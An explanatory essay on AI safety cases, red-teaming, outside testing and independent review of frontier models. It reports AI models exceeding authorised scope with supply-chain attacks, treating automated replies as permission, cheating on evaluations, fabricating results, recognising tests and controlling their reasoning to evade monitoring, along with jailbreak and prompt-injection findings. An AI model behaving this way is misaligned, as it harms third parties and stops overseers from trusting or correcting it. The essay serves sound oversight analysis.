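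Their top claim is that releasing M through the company's own products, with the current safeguards on, will not materially help anyone with only basic technical training to make a biological weapon in the next six months. This claim is close to the "strong argument" that Anthropic recommends all frontier developers make about models with this ability. In Anthropic's version, individuals and small teams must not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or by stealing the model's weights. Anthropic expects a developer to need safeguards that are hard to circumvent reliably, and precautions against opportunistic theft.

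The authors divide the top claim into five sub-claims.

| | Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer knows which kinds of help would matter to a novice | Separate interviews with 12 biosecurity experts |
| 2 | The filters block nearly all direct requests for that help | A test in which the filters blocked 1,990 of 2,000 requests |
| 3 | A novice who tries to trick the filters will lose the account before getting enough help | A month of attacks by a red team, on dates that the monitoring staff did not know |
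| 4 | A novice can't get an account with looser filters | An inspection of 300 applications for such accounts |
| 5 | A novice can't get a copy of the weights | A security firm's attempt to steal them |

The top claim depends on all five being true, and on a side-claim that there is no other way to get help from M. The operating conditions exclude some uses, such as retraining by customers, which could weaken M's refusals. The authors must revise the case if the developer changes the filters. They also assume some things without arguing for them, such as that the red team's attacks resemble what a determined novice would try.

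### Three kinds of defeater

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of a safety case. Barrett and colleagues classify defeaters by what they attack, as rebutting, undermining or undercutting.

A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. Suppose a volunteer with no training in biology opens several accounts, asks M for a little help through each, and gets enough help to matter before the company closes any of them. Sub-claim 3 is then false. Better documentation can't make it true, so the developer has to change the safeguards or give up the claim.

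An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. For example, an engineer might discover that 1,500 of the 2,000 test requests were also in the filters' training data. A filter should do well on requests it was trained on, so the score of 99.5 per cent is weak evidence for sub-claim 2. The sub-claim may still be true, but the developer has to run the test again with new requests to find out.

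An undercutting defeater is a reason the claim does not follow from the evidence, even though the evidence is sound. Suppose all 2,000 requests were new and the staff graded them correctly, but every request was a single message in English. The test then gives little reason to believe that the filters would stop someone who wrote in another language or approached the subject gradually over 20 messages. The developer can test those cases too, or limit the claim to single messages in English.

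Critics need different kinds of access to find each kind of problem. Someone with only the written case can notice that the requests were all in English, if the case includes that detail. Discovering that the requests were also in the training data requires access to the company's records, and showing that the safeguards fail usually requires access to the model and time to attack it.

A defeater can also be wrong. If experts examine what the volunteer got from M and conclude that it would not have worked, sub-claim 3 survives. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers choose which doubts to tackle first by considering how much each one affects confidence in the top claim, how it affects the logic of the case, how likely it is to prove correct and how much work it would take to resolve. This is sensible, but it could postpone the most laborious doubts until just before launch, when staff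 have the least time to investigate them and are most tempted to leave them unresolved.

### Doubts that remain

*Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), by John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, builds a method around defeaters. It draws on an idea that goes back to Francis Bacon. One unfavourable observation can refute a claim that many favourable ones support, so people should become more confident in a claim as they eliminate the reasons it might be false, and not merely as they collect support for it.

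An author who follows the method asks what could make each claim false, each piece of evidence unreliable, and each inference fail. The author then looks for evidence against each doubt and questions that evidence in the same way. Each line of questioning ends either at a point too obvious to reasonably dispute or at a doubt the author can't eliminate. Any such doubt stays in the diagram as a reason to be less than fully confident in everything above it.

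Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, has three stages. The people writing the safety argument first make the positive case, using deductive steps wherever possible and weighty evidence at the end of each branch. They then look for defeaters and try to resolve them. Finally, they record the remaining doubts and assess whether these are acceptable for deployment. Bloomfield and Rushby, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, want the writers to be confident that "no credible doubts remain that could change the decision".

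The two methods would treat a surviving doubt about M somewhat differently. Suppose the developer has tested the filters in 40 languages and can't rule out that they fail in some others. Under eliminative argumentation, the author would keep this doubt visible in the argument and claim less confidence in sub-claim 2. Assurance 2.0 also calls for a decision about the doubt. The author might argue that few novices could use the untested languages, or the developer might block those languages until it has tested them.

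The further step helps an executive, who has to make a decision and can't do much with a bare list of worries. But whether a doubt "could change the decision" depends on who is deciding. An executive eager to launch may dismiss a doubt that would make a more cautious one wait, so the people writing a safety case could meet the standard partly by knowing which doubts their executive would dismiss.

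### The arithmetic of confidence

Suppose reviewers are 95 per cent confident in each of the five sub-claims about M. Suppose also that the sub-claims are independent, so that learning whether one is true would not change anyone's confidence in the others. The top claim needs all five, so the reviewers multiply:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

They should therefore be only about 77 per cent confident that the whole argument holds, even though they would probably say they are nearly certain of each part. The 23 per cent chance that the argument fails somewhere is much higher than the chance of an attack, because M may turn out to be harmless for reasons the authors never considered.

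The reviewers would need about 99 per cent confidence in each of the five to be 95 per cent confident in all of them together. Barrett and colleagues did this calculation for a seven-component fragment of their cyber case and found that 95 per cent confidence in the overall claim required 99.3 per cent in every component. They doubted that developers could reach such figures, especially for judgements about the future, and expected a complete case to be harder still.

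They used two methods from Assurance 2.0. One multiplies the probabilities, as above. The other adds up the doubts, so five doubts of 5 per cent total 25 per cent, which leaves a probability of at least 75 per cent for the top claim. Adding is slightly more pessimistic, but it works whether or not the sub-claims are independent, provided that the 95 per cent figures are correct.

Those figures can be wrong if several sub-claims share a flaw. If the developer used a single AI model to summarise the expert interviews, grade the filter test, read the red team's transcripts, screen the applications and search the security logs, a weakness in that model could spoil all five sets of evidence. The flaw might not be accidental, given Anthropic's concern that models could tamper with the evidence about their own safety.

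Suppose the reviewers reached their 95 per cent figures by assuming that the grader works. If there is a 10 per cent chance that it doesn't, and each sub-claim then has only a 50 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true falls from 77 to about 70 per cent. More tests with the same grader can't raise that chance above about 90 per cent, even if they make the reviewers certain of all five sub-claims on the assumption that the grader works.

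Shared flaws are also dangerous when one safeguard is supposed to catch what another misses. If the filters and the account monitoring each miss one harmful attempt in ten, together they should miss one in a hundred, but only if they fail independently. If the same disguise gets past both, they could miss as many as one in ten, and the second safeguard adds no protection against anyone who knows that disguise.

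For the same reason, two favourable tests may be worth little more than one. Suppose that after one test the reviewers are 80 per cent sure of a sub-claim, and that the safeguards will certainly pass a second test if the sub-claim is true. If it is false and the second test works quite differently from the first, the safeguards might have a 30 per cent chance of passing. A pass then raises the reviewers' confidence to 93 per cent. But if the second test is almost a copy of the first, safeguards that passed one through luck or a defect in the test will probably pass the other. If their chance of passing when the sub-claim is false is 90 per cent, a second pass raises confidence only to 82 per cent. The number of tests is therefore a poor guide to how much they establish, even apart from the statistical limits of each one.

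All of these calculations start with numbers that somebody chose, and many safety engineers distrust them. Barrett and colleagues report that, of 19 practitioners interviewed, one had a positive opinion of putting numbers on confidence, 13 had negative views and five were neutral or unclear. Bloomfield and Rushby advise against taking their own method's final figure at face value. They would use it to compare two versions of an argument or to find where more work would help most. To make the starting numbers more reproducible, Barrett and colleagues had language models play a panel of experts who estimate the probabilities. This makes the exercise easier for an outsider to repeat, but similar language models may well have similar blind spots.

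Since the probabilities are so doubtful, an author could count doubts instead. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein record how many doubts an author has identified and how many have been eliminated, but they warn against reading the result as a fraction. If M's safety case lists ten doubts and eliminates nine, 90 per cent confidence isn't justified, because the tenth doubt may be far more serious than the other nine combined.

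The count also depends on how the authors divide up their doubts. If they replaced one eliminated doubt about languages with 11 separate doubts about 11 languages, they would have eliminated 19 out of 20 without doing any new work. A colleague who thought of a real new problem would lower the score by adding a doubt the authors hadn't yet answered. A company that rewarded staff for a high score would therefore be encouraging them to list doubts that are easy to eliminate. The total number of doubts is also unknown, because no count can include problems that nobody has thought of.

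### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticized safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) for encouraging confirmation bias. She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will interpret unclear evidence as support. This bias affects even honest and competent people. The engineers who build a system already try to make it safe and usually believe they have succeeded, so in Leveson's view a safety analyst adds something by trying to show that it is unsafe. She also complained that most of the literature on safety cases was opinion or advice on how to write one, with little research into whether they worked.

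Suppose the red team in M's case made 200 attempts in its month, and M gave part of an answer in three of them. An author writing up sub-claim 3 will naturally ask whether any of the three answers gave enough help, and may correctly conclude that none did. An analyst assigned to show that M is dangerous would try combining them. Both would be working honestly from the same transcripts, but only the analyst is likely to discover that the three partial answers form a complete one.

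Some defenders reply that Leveson describes bad safety cases. Tim Kelly of the University of York had already catalogued several kinds in *Are Safety Cases Working?* (2008), including the "apologetic" case, whose authors avoid uncomfortable truths because a redesign would cost too much. He also observed that organisations often have people who can write a safety case but lack people who can challenge one. On this view, the method is sound, and companies should write better cases and find better critics.

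This is fair, but if people under commercial pressure regularly misuse a method in the same way, as the inquiry into the fatal loss of a British Nimrod found with the aircraft's safety case, an AI developer with a launch date should expect to misuse it too.

A better reply is that the people writing a safety case can make the search for defeaters part of their method, as eliminative argumentation and Assurance 2.0 both do. Defenders can add that confirmation bias affects every kind of approval, and that a safety case at least sets out the reasoning so a critic can find the weak step. A 200-page collection of test results may contain the same mistake, but it would be much harder to see.

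How well this works depends on who searches for defeaters. People who list the defeaters to their own argument will tend to list those they can answer, and they may not notice this. Barrett and colleagues accept that developers have "inevitable blindspots" about their own systems. They recommend challengers inside and outside the company whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the reasoning, and they consider the outsiders necessary for a comprehensive and credible search.

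That recommendation brings the defenders close to Leveson, since both sides want someone to try to show that the system is unsafe. They still disagree about whether this critic should start from a document that argues for safety. Such a document makes the critic's work quicker but also influences where the critic looks. Some proposals avoid this problem by having an opponent write a separate case for the risk.

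### OpenAI's dissent reports

OpenAI has gone some way towards assigning such a person. On 28 September 2026, the day news broke that GPT-6.1 Astra had been shelved, it published guidelines for its training runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It admits that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

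The fullest account of the operational rules is *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language report by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) for the financial news site Wallstreetcn. After the training team finishes its safety case, another person looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissent report. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the training run.

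These rules are much stronger than the ones for releasing a model, under which the chief executive can overrule the advisers. The Safety and Security Committee also gets access to the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check whether it is true. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI wants a plan ready to pause every affected run immediately.

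A lot depends on who writes the dissent report. Bu's wording could mean someone on the same team or someone from a different one. A teammate would probably know more about the run but find it more awkward to call it unsafe. The dissenter would also need time and access to the model. OpenAI says it is still putting the guidelines into practice and expects them to change, so these details may not be settled.

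*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), gives the heading for this part of the guidelines as "Dissents (pre-mortems)". In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a project has already failed and try to explain why. That could make objecting easier, because nobody has to predict a failure. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thought the guidelines would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice if it fully implemented them. He would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that the power to object isn't concentrated at one level of management. He worried about how the guidelines list risks, and didn't think completing everything on the list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

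The guidelines are also limited to reinforcement learning and do not cover internal use or public release, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out. The Preparedness Framework does cover release but has no dissent report.

OpenAI returned to the subject on 18 November, in the post that mentions possible review by the Safety Advisory Group. The post describes how a model moves from research through internal use to public release, with a safety review required between stages. A safety review can be thorough without being adversarial, because a reviewer has to judge the case fairly, while whoever writes a dissent report has to look for ways to defeat it.

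Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its work from within the company. Its statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, described their first assessments as "complementing our safety cases". These assessments also begin with training and internal use. A developer that followed the September guidelines exactly would have a dissent report on the training run behind M, but might have none on the decision to release M.

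## What red teams and outside testers find before release

When nobody writes a dissent report on a release, much of the evidence against it comes from people who attack the model before launch. Some work for the developer, and others for security firms, research groups or governments. The developer usually sets the terms of their work, and if those terms are narrow, finding no problems can be weak evidence that the model is safe.

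### The terms of a test

Before a test starts, the developer and the testers have to agree on its scope and length, which version of the model to test, how much of the model's workings the testers can see, whether the safeguards are on, and who receives the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that these terms can vary widely for a single model.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days and could read its chain of thought on two of them. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, received a helpful-only version and two versions with safeguards. Four private firms attacked the safeguards through a testing connection that showed which layer had blocked each attempt, information that ordinary customers can't see.

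Testers run a model with its safeguards off to measure what it can do, and with them on to measure how well the safeguards work. A safeguarded version of Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also allowed slightly fewer harmless requests, 95.3 per cent compared with 99 per cent. The 17.1 per cent of harmful requests that Astra didn't refuse were not all successful attacks, because its answers can differ a lot in how dangerous they are.

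A developer may also keep adjusting a model while outsiders test it. After the British government published alarming test results for GPT-6.2 Astra in December 2026, OpenAI replied that the testers had used a pre-release version and that the public one had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. That is a fair objection, but a reassuring result from a pre-release version might not hold for the public one either.

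### Staff, contractors and bounty hunters

OpenAI's own red team can read the model's chain of thought and the internal policies behind the safeguards, which makes weaknesses easier to find. One part of its automated attack on Astra used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computing needed to run Astra itself. The team can also pass findings straight to the engineers who can fix them, but its members work for the same company as those engineers and presumably feel the same pressure to launch.

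Contractors bring skills that the developer may lack. Irregular, a security lab, gave Astra 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware. Each challenge had an objective but no planted flaw or prepared route, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. Outside testers do not always find more cause for alarm than the developer does. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, whereas OpenAI's own experts had watched Astra break into a well-defended browser.

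The four private firms had worked with OpenAI on several launches, which OpenAI values because the firms learn its policies and refine their attacks over time. The firms also have reason to want the next contract, although a client might eventually stop paying a red team that never found anything.

A bug bounty pays anyone who meets its conditions for each flaw they report, so it attracts attackers the developer would never have thought to hire. But an unclaimed bounty is hard to interpret, because the model may be robust or the reward may be too small to interest anyone good enough to break it.

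### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models, often before release. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a minister described the aim of this testing as finding and fixing vulnerabilities before systems come into wide use. By December 2025, AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. However, the time its red team needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of forbidden request, rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models.

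AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In late 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute, the two bodies jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

Government testers may have more influence than private ones when officials can delay a launch. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the model's limited preview came at the US government's request. That influence comes from the officials' position, since testing a model does not by itself give an institute a say in whether the developer releases it.

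### Reporting a failure without arguing against release

The results of these tests go mainly to the developer. At OpenAI, staff track what the private firms find and whether anyone has fixed it. The same staff write the Safeguards Report, so the approver may see a tester's finding only in a summary by the people whose safeguards it calls into question.

Red teams and outside testers normally have no vote on a release and no duty to argue against it. They report what failed, under which conditions, and perhaps how serious it was. Careful testers also claim no more than their own results support. For example, AISI found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but made no claim about how well OpenAI could monitor the model overall. This restraint is good science, but it also means that nobody has to consider whether the findings from AISI, Apollo and SecureBio are together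 a reason to delay the release.

Confidentiality agreements can also limit what testers publish. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text before publication. METR understood that these teams were checking for confidential information, and it did not change any conclusions at their request. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, while calling it an excellent step forward.

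### What happened to the findings about Astra

OpenAI fixed some of the problems that testers found in Astra, accepted others and left some open at launch.

| Finding | Found by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New jailbreaks that drew out help with developing cyberattacks | OpenAI's automated red team | Fixed; OpenAI went on testing the fixes |
| A label in a biology test that gave away part of the answer | OpenAI staff reading transcripts | OpenAI retired the test |
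| A chain of thought that reveals less and that the model can control more | OpenAI and AISI | Accepted for this release; OpenAI is investigating the cause |
| Attacks outside the permitted scope of simulated security exercises | AISI | Open; AISI was still running follow-up experiments |
| Up to 80 per cent of reasoning summaries missing in long cyber tasks | AISI | Open; AISI warned that this could undermine monitoring |

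OpenAI could fix a particular jailbreak before launch, but it had no comparable fix for a model that reveals less of its reasoning. It promised not to accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned. OpenAI didn't specify the limit, so it may be hard to tell when a future model has passed it.

### What 1,000 clean trials establish

Suppose a red team attacks a model 1,000 times and never succeeds. Let *p* be the model's true chance of failing in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that would make such a clean record only 5 per cent likely:

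(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 1,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.3 per cent. If users made a million similar requests, the model could fail on 3,000 of them without contradicting the test result. The red team would need about three million clean trials to lower the bound to one in a million.

The formula also assumes that the trials resemble the situations people care about. Apollo ran a simulated research task 20,000 times with prompts that explained why inaccurate data would cause harm, and Astra never falsified a label. The formula puts the failure rate for such prompts below 0.015 per cent. In 10,000 runs without the explanation, Astra falsified labels 17 times, or 0.17 per cent, more than ten times that bound.

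Repeating a test can also make the sample look larger than it is. If 1,000 trials consist of 20 situations run 50 times each, and the model nearly always behaves the same way in a given situation, the red team has effectively run about 20 trials, and the upper bound is about 14 per cent.

The bound is even less reliable against adaptive attackers, because they revise attempts that nearly worked instead of choosing new ones at random. Gray Swan, a company that tests resistance to attacks, measured how often malicious instructions hidden in other material could misdirect Astra. It estimated an 8.5 per cent chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario, compared with 27 per cent for Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can reuse any attempt that succeeds.

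A universal jailbreak is worse still, because it might never turn up in 1,000 trials and then work nearly every time for someone who knows it. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks likely exist for any model of this kind. In February 2026, AISI presented an automated technique for generating them against the best-defended systems. The four private firms found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to get past the policies and leave the model capable enough to be useful. Their result is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out lesser failures or a better attack later.

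### AISI's simulations of GPT-6 Astra

AISI's most important test of Astra resembled an accident in AISI's own testing. In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The programmer Simon Willison was not at all surprised, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters.

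AISI tested Astra in a simulation that could not reach any real systems. Other AI models stood in for the tools and websites. AISI gave Astra a difficult security exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. It watched whether Astra would go outside the scope of the exercise and attempt a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on.

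In the results OpenAI published at launch on 3 September, Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent, when the instructions did not mention internet access. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the figure fell to 2 in 500. Clearer instructions evidently help a great deal, though with so few failures the true rate could still be about 1.3 per cent. Astra often considered the scope in its chain of thought and went beyond it anyway, so it wasn't simply unaware of the limit.

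AISI published a comparison with older models on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The 29.2 per cent figure can't come from the same count as the 12 per cent figure, so the difference isn't evidence that Astra got worse. Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. The automated reply was to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated.

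AISI had turned off the cyber filters, which are designed to block this behaviour, and had chosen a situation likely to provoke it, so these figures don't estimate how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use. But the comparison with Sol still matters, because OpenAI's own test also obstructed a model's work and gave it an opportunity to go beyond its task, yet had the opposite result. In that test, a recreation of the Hugging Face incident, only Sol attacked the surrounding systems.

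OpenAI listed seven main safety points at the top of the system card, and AISI's finding wasn't among them. One of the seven was that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI reported the 60 failures in the section on outside testing, but didn't say there that Sol did better on AISI's test. On 9 September OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

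### METR's three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of Sol, published on 26 June 2026, was difficult because the model cheated. METR measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

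METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same tools. The estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
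| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the test can reliably measure |

A customer who wants honest work should count a cheating attempt as a failure. Someone worried about what the model could achieve by any means might count it as a success, though finding a bug in a test doesn't prove the model could have done the task. Discarding the attempts, which sounds neutral, left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

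METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it was less independent than an approver might assume from METR's name.

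The cheating itself was also a finding. R&D World reported that OpenAI acknowledged cases of Sol cheating on tasks and fabricating research results. In July, AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An approver who sees only one score doesn't learn about the cheating, and may not realise that a different scoring rule would have made the score more than 20 times as high.

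### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises that it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, so a clean result is weaker evidence that the model is safe. AI developers and testers call this recognition "evaluation awareness" and usually measure it by searching the model's chain of thought for remarks about being tested.

Apollo found such remarks in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6 per cent. Given the high level of awareness and the limited time, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weren't substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment.

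Suppose a model passes 1,000 trials but recognises that it is being tested in half of them. If those 500 trials reveal nothing about its ordinary behaviour, the upper bound on its failure rate doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 per cent. The evidence is weaker still if the model recognises the most tempting situations because they look the most artificial, which would leave only the easy trials as evidence.

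A search of the chain of thought can also miss awareness that the model doesn't write down. OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In passages of moderate length, Astra succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time and Sol 16.1 per cent. The measured rates of awareness may therefore be too low, especially for models best at controlling what they write.

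Some evidence favours OpenAI. It replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and found about half as many severe problems with Astra as with Sol. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of these replays and Sol in 2.8 per cent, but on tasks where neither model showed any awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer severe problems. The replays were also fairly realistic. When an AI judge compared Astra's simulated runs with the real ones, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean that it couldn't tell them apart.

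Test awareness can also make alarming results less worrying. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and if it attacked only because it correctly believed that nothing was real, the 29.2 per cent figure is much less worrying. AISI named this as the main limitation of its results. But a model that behaves badly only when it thinks nothing is real is still dangerous if it is sometimes wrong, and in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their limits.

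In June, METR wrote that it took some comfort from Sol's obvious misbehaviour, because a developer that could catch it would probably catch worse tendencies too. METR added that it might become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. Astra arrived ten weeks later with fewer recorded problems in OpenAI's tests and more control over its written reasoning. Both changes could be the result of better training, or of Astra learning what its testers look for. METR thinks an ordinary pre-release evaluation can't determine which explanation is right, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

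### How long testers get

In 2025, the press reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, which caused alarm. Those reports concern models now several generations old. OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.6 had the company's "most extensive evaluation period yet" before general release, with human and automated red teaming.

Outside testers still had little time with Astra. Apollo had three days. AISI could not complete its tests of how well Astra might evade monitoring while working as an agent, and it reported that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. OpenAI recognised only four weeks before the release that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, so everyone who tested the safeguards against that danger had to work quickly.

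More capable models also take longer to test. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted route for an attacker. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into the network, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI published the result on 1 December, about two weeks after the model's release.

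A mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position, which made the test easier than AISI had intended. The test also had no human defenders, and the models' safeguards were off. But AISI thought a larger budget or human guidance could produce even stronger results. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median time for successful runs of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Testers can run many attempts at once, but with only three days of access to GPT-6 Astra, as Apollo had, they could not run a typical attempt, study it, change the test and run it again.

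## Independent review of the developer's conclusion

Apollo would have learned much more about Astra in three months than it did in three days, but someone would still have had to judge whether OpenAI drew the right conclusion from everyone's results. Developers used to make this judgment mostly by themselves. Some have begun to let outsiders read the safety argument, ask for the evidence behind it and publish their disagreements.

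The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several leading developers set up, distinguishes this work from testing. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders examine how a developer carried out its own assessment and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. In a robustness assessment, they use their own methods. AISI's simulations of Astra were closer to a robustness assessment, because AISI designed the test and measured the model's behaviour itself. OpenAI similarly describes independent tests before release as open-ended work that supplements the evaluations under its own framework. Such tests add evidence, but the people who run them don't necessarily see the developer's other evidence.

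### Sound conclusions and kept promises

A company can also ask outsiders to check whether it followed its own rules, but compliance may have little to do with whether its conclusions are right. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. The delay led to better evidence because it gave staff time to draw more out of the models. Anthropic also found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as giving a model several attempts and keeping the best. This was potentially more serious because such tests may underestimate what a model can do, although Anthropic thought a large underestimate unlikely.

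Aidan Homewood and colleagues examine outside checks of this kind in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). They expect such reviews to reassure outsiders and make companies more likely to keep their commitments. The drawbacks they identify include the risk of leaks, the expense, and damage to a company's reputation if the result is bad. They describe minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions, which differ in who does the review, what the reviewers may see, how much they disclose and how their findings affect decisions about a model.

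Anthropic commissions a yearly compliance review. The company has separate rules for outside reviewers who judge whether a Risk Report is sound.

### When Anthropic must get a review

Section 3.6 of Anthropic's policy commits the company to work towards comprehensive, public reviews of its Risk Reports. Anthropic calls this an experiment, since no well-established organisations or procedures exist for such reviews. The policy requires a review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

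A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses it if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing so much of the research. Doubling the speed means fitting two years' progress into one, which takes much more than doubling the yearly gain. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, the combined yearly gain is 3 × 3 = 9-fold, and at twice the speed it would be 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

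A report counts as significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. Any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the Board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can make that judgement. The 200 or more employees who see the unredacted report can also object that the public version leaves out too much.

A review is mandatory only when the model is highly capable and the report on it is heavily redacted. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon doesn't count as highly capable for that reason alone, so Anthropic could publish a heavily redacted report on it without a mandatory review. An unredacted report on a highly capable model wouldn't need one either. Exempting unredacted reports makes some sense, because any expert could read and criticise them. But an appointed reviewer can also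 question the company and expect answers, which most readers can't.

GovAI criticised the conditions in the February 2026 version of the policy as narrow and warned that in the meantime Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". Since April the Trust has been able to request a review of all or part of any Risk Report, whether or not the model is highly capable. This largely resolves the objection if the trustees use the power. However, the policy allows such a review to be private, so the public might never learn that the reviewer disagreed.

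### Who may review, and what they must report

Anthropic selects the reviewers, but it must consult the Board and get the Trust's approval. Reviewers need significant experience in testing for dangerous capabilities and should know how such tests can give misleading results.

The rules on conflicts of interest bar a reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and anyone above them in the reporting chain from having a financial interest in Anthropic. These people also may not have family, romantic or household ties to anyone at Anthropic. The company wants reviewers with good reasons to be candid, which rules out, for example, teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The word "entirely" would still allow a reviewer that gets most of its income from AI developers.

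Reviewers see the whole report, including sensitive passages, except for anything Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They must address whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, whether they disagree with any key claim and why, and what would reduce the risk further. They also judge the redactions, including whether any redacted passage is material to a disagreement. Apart from confidential information, they may publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

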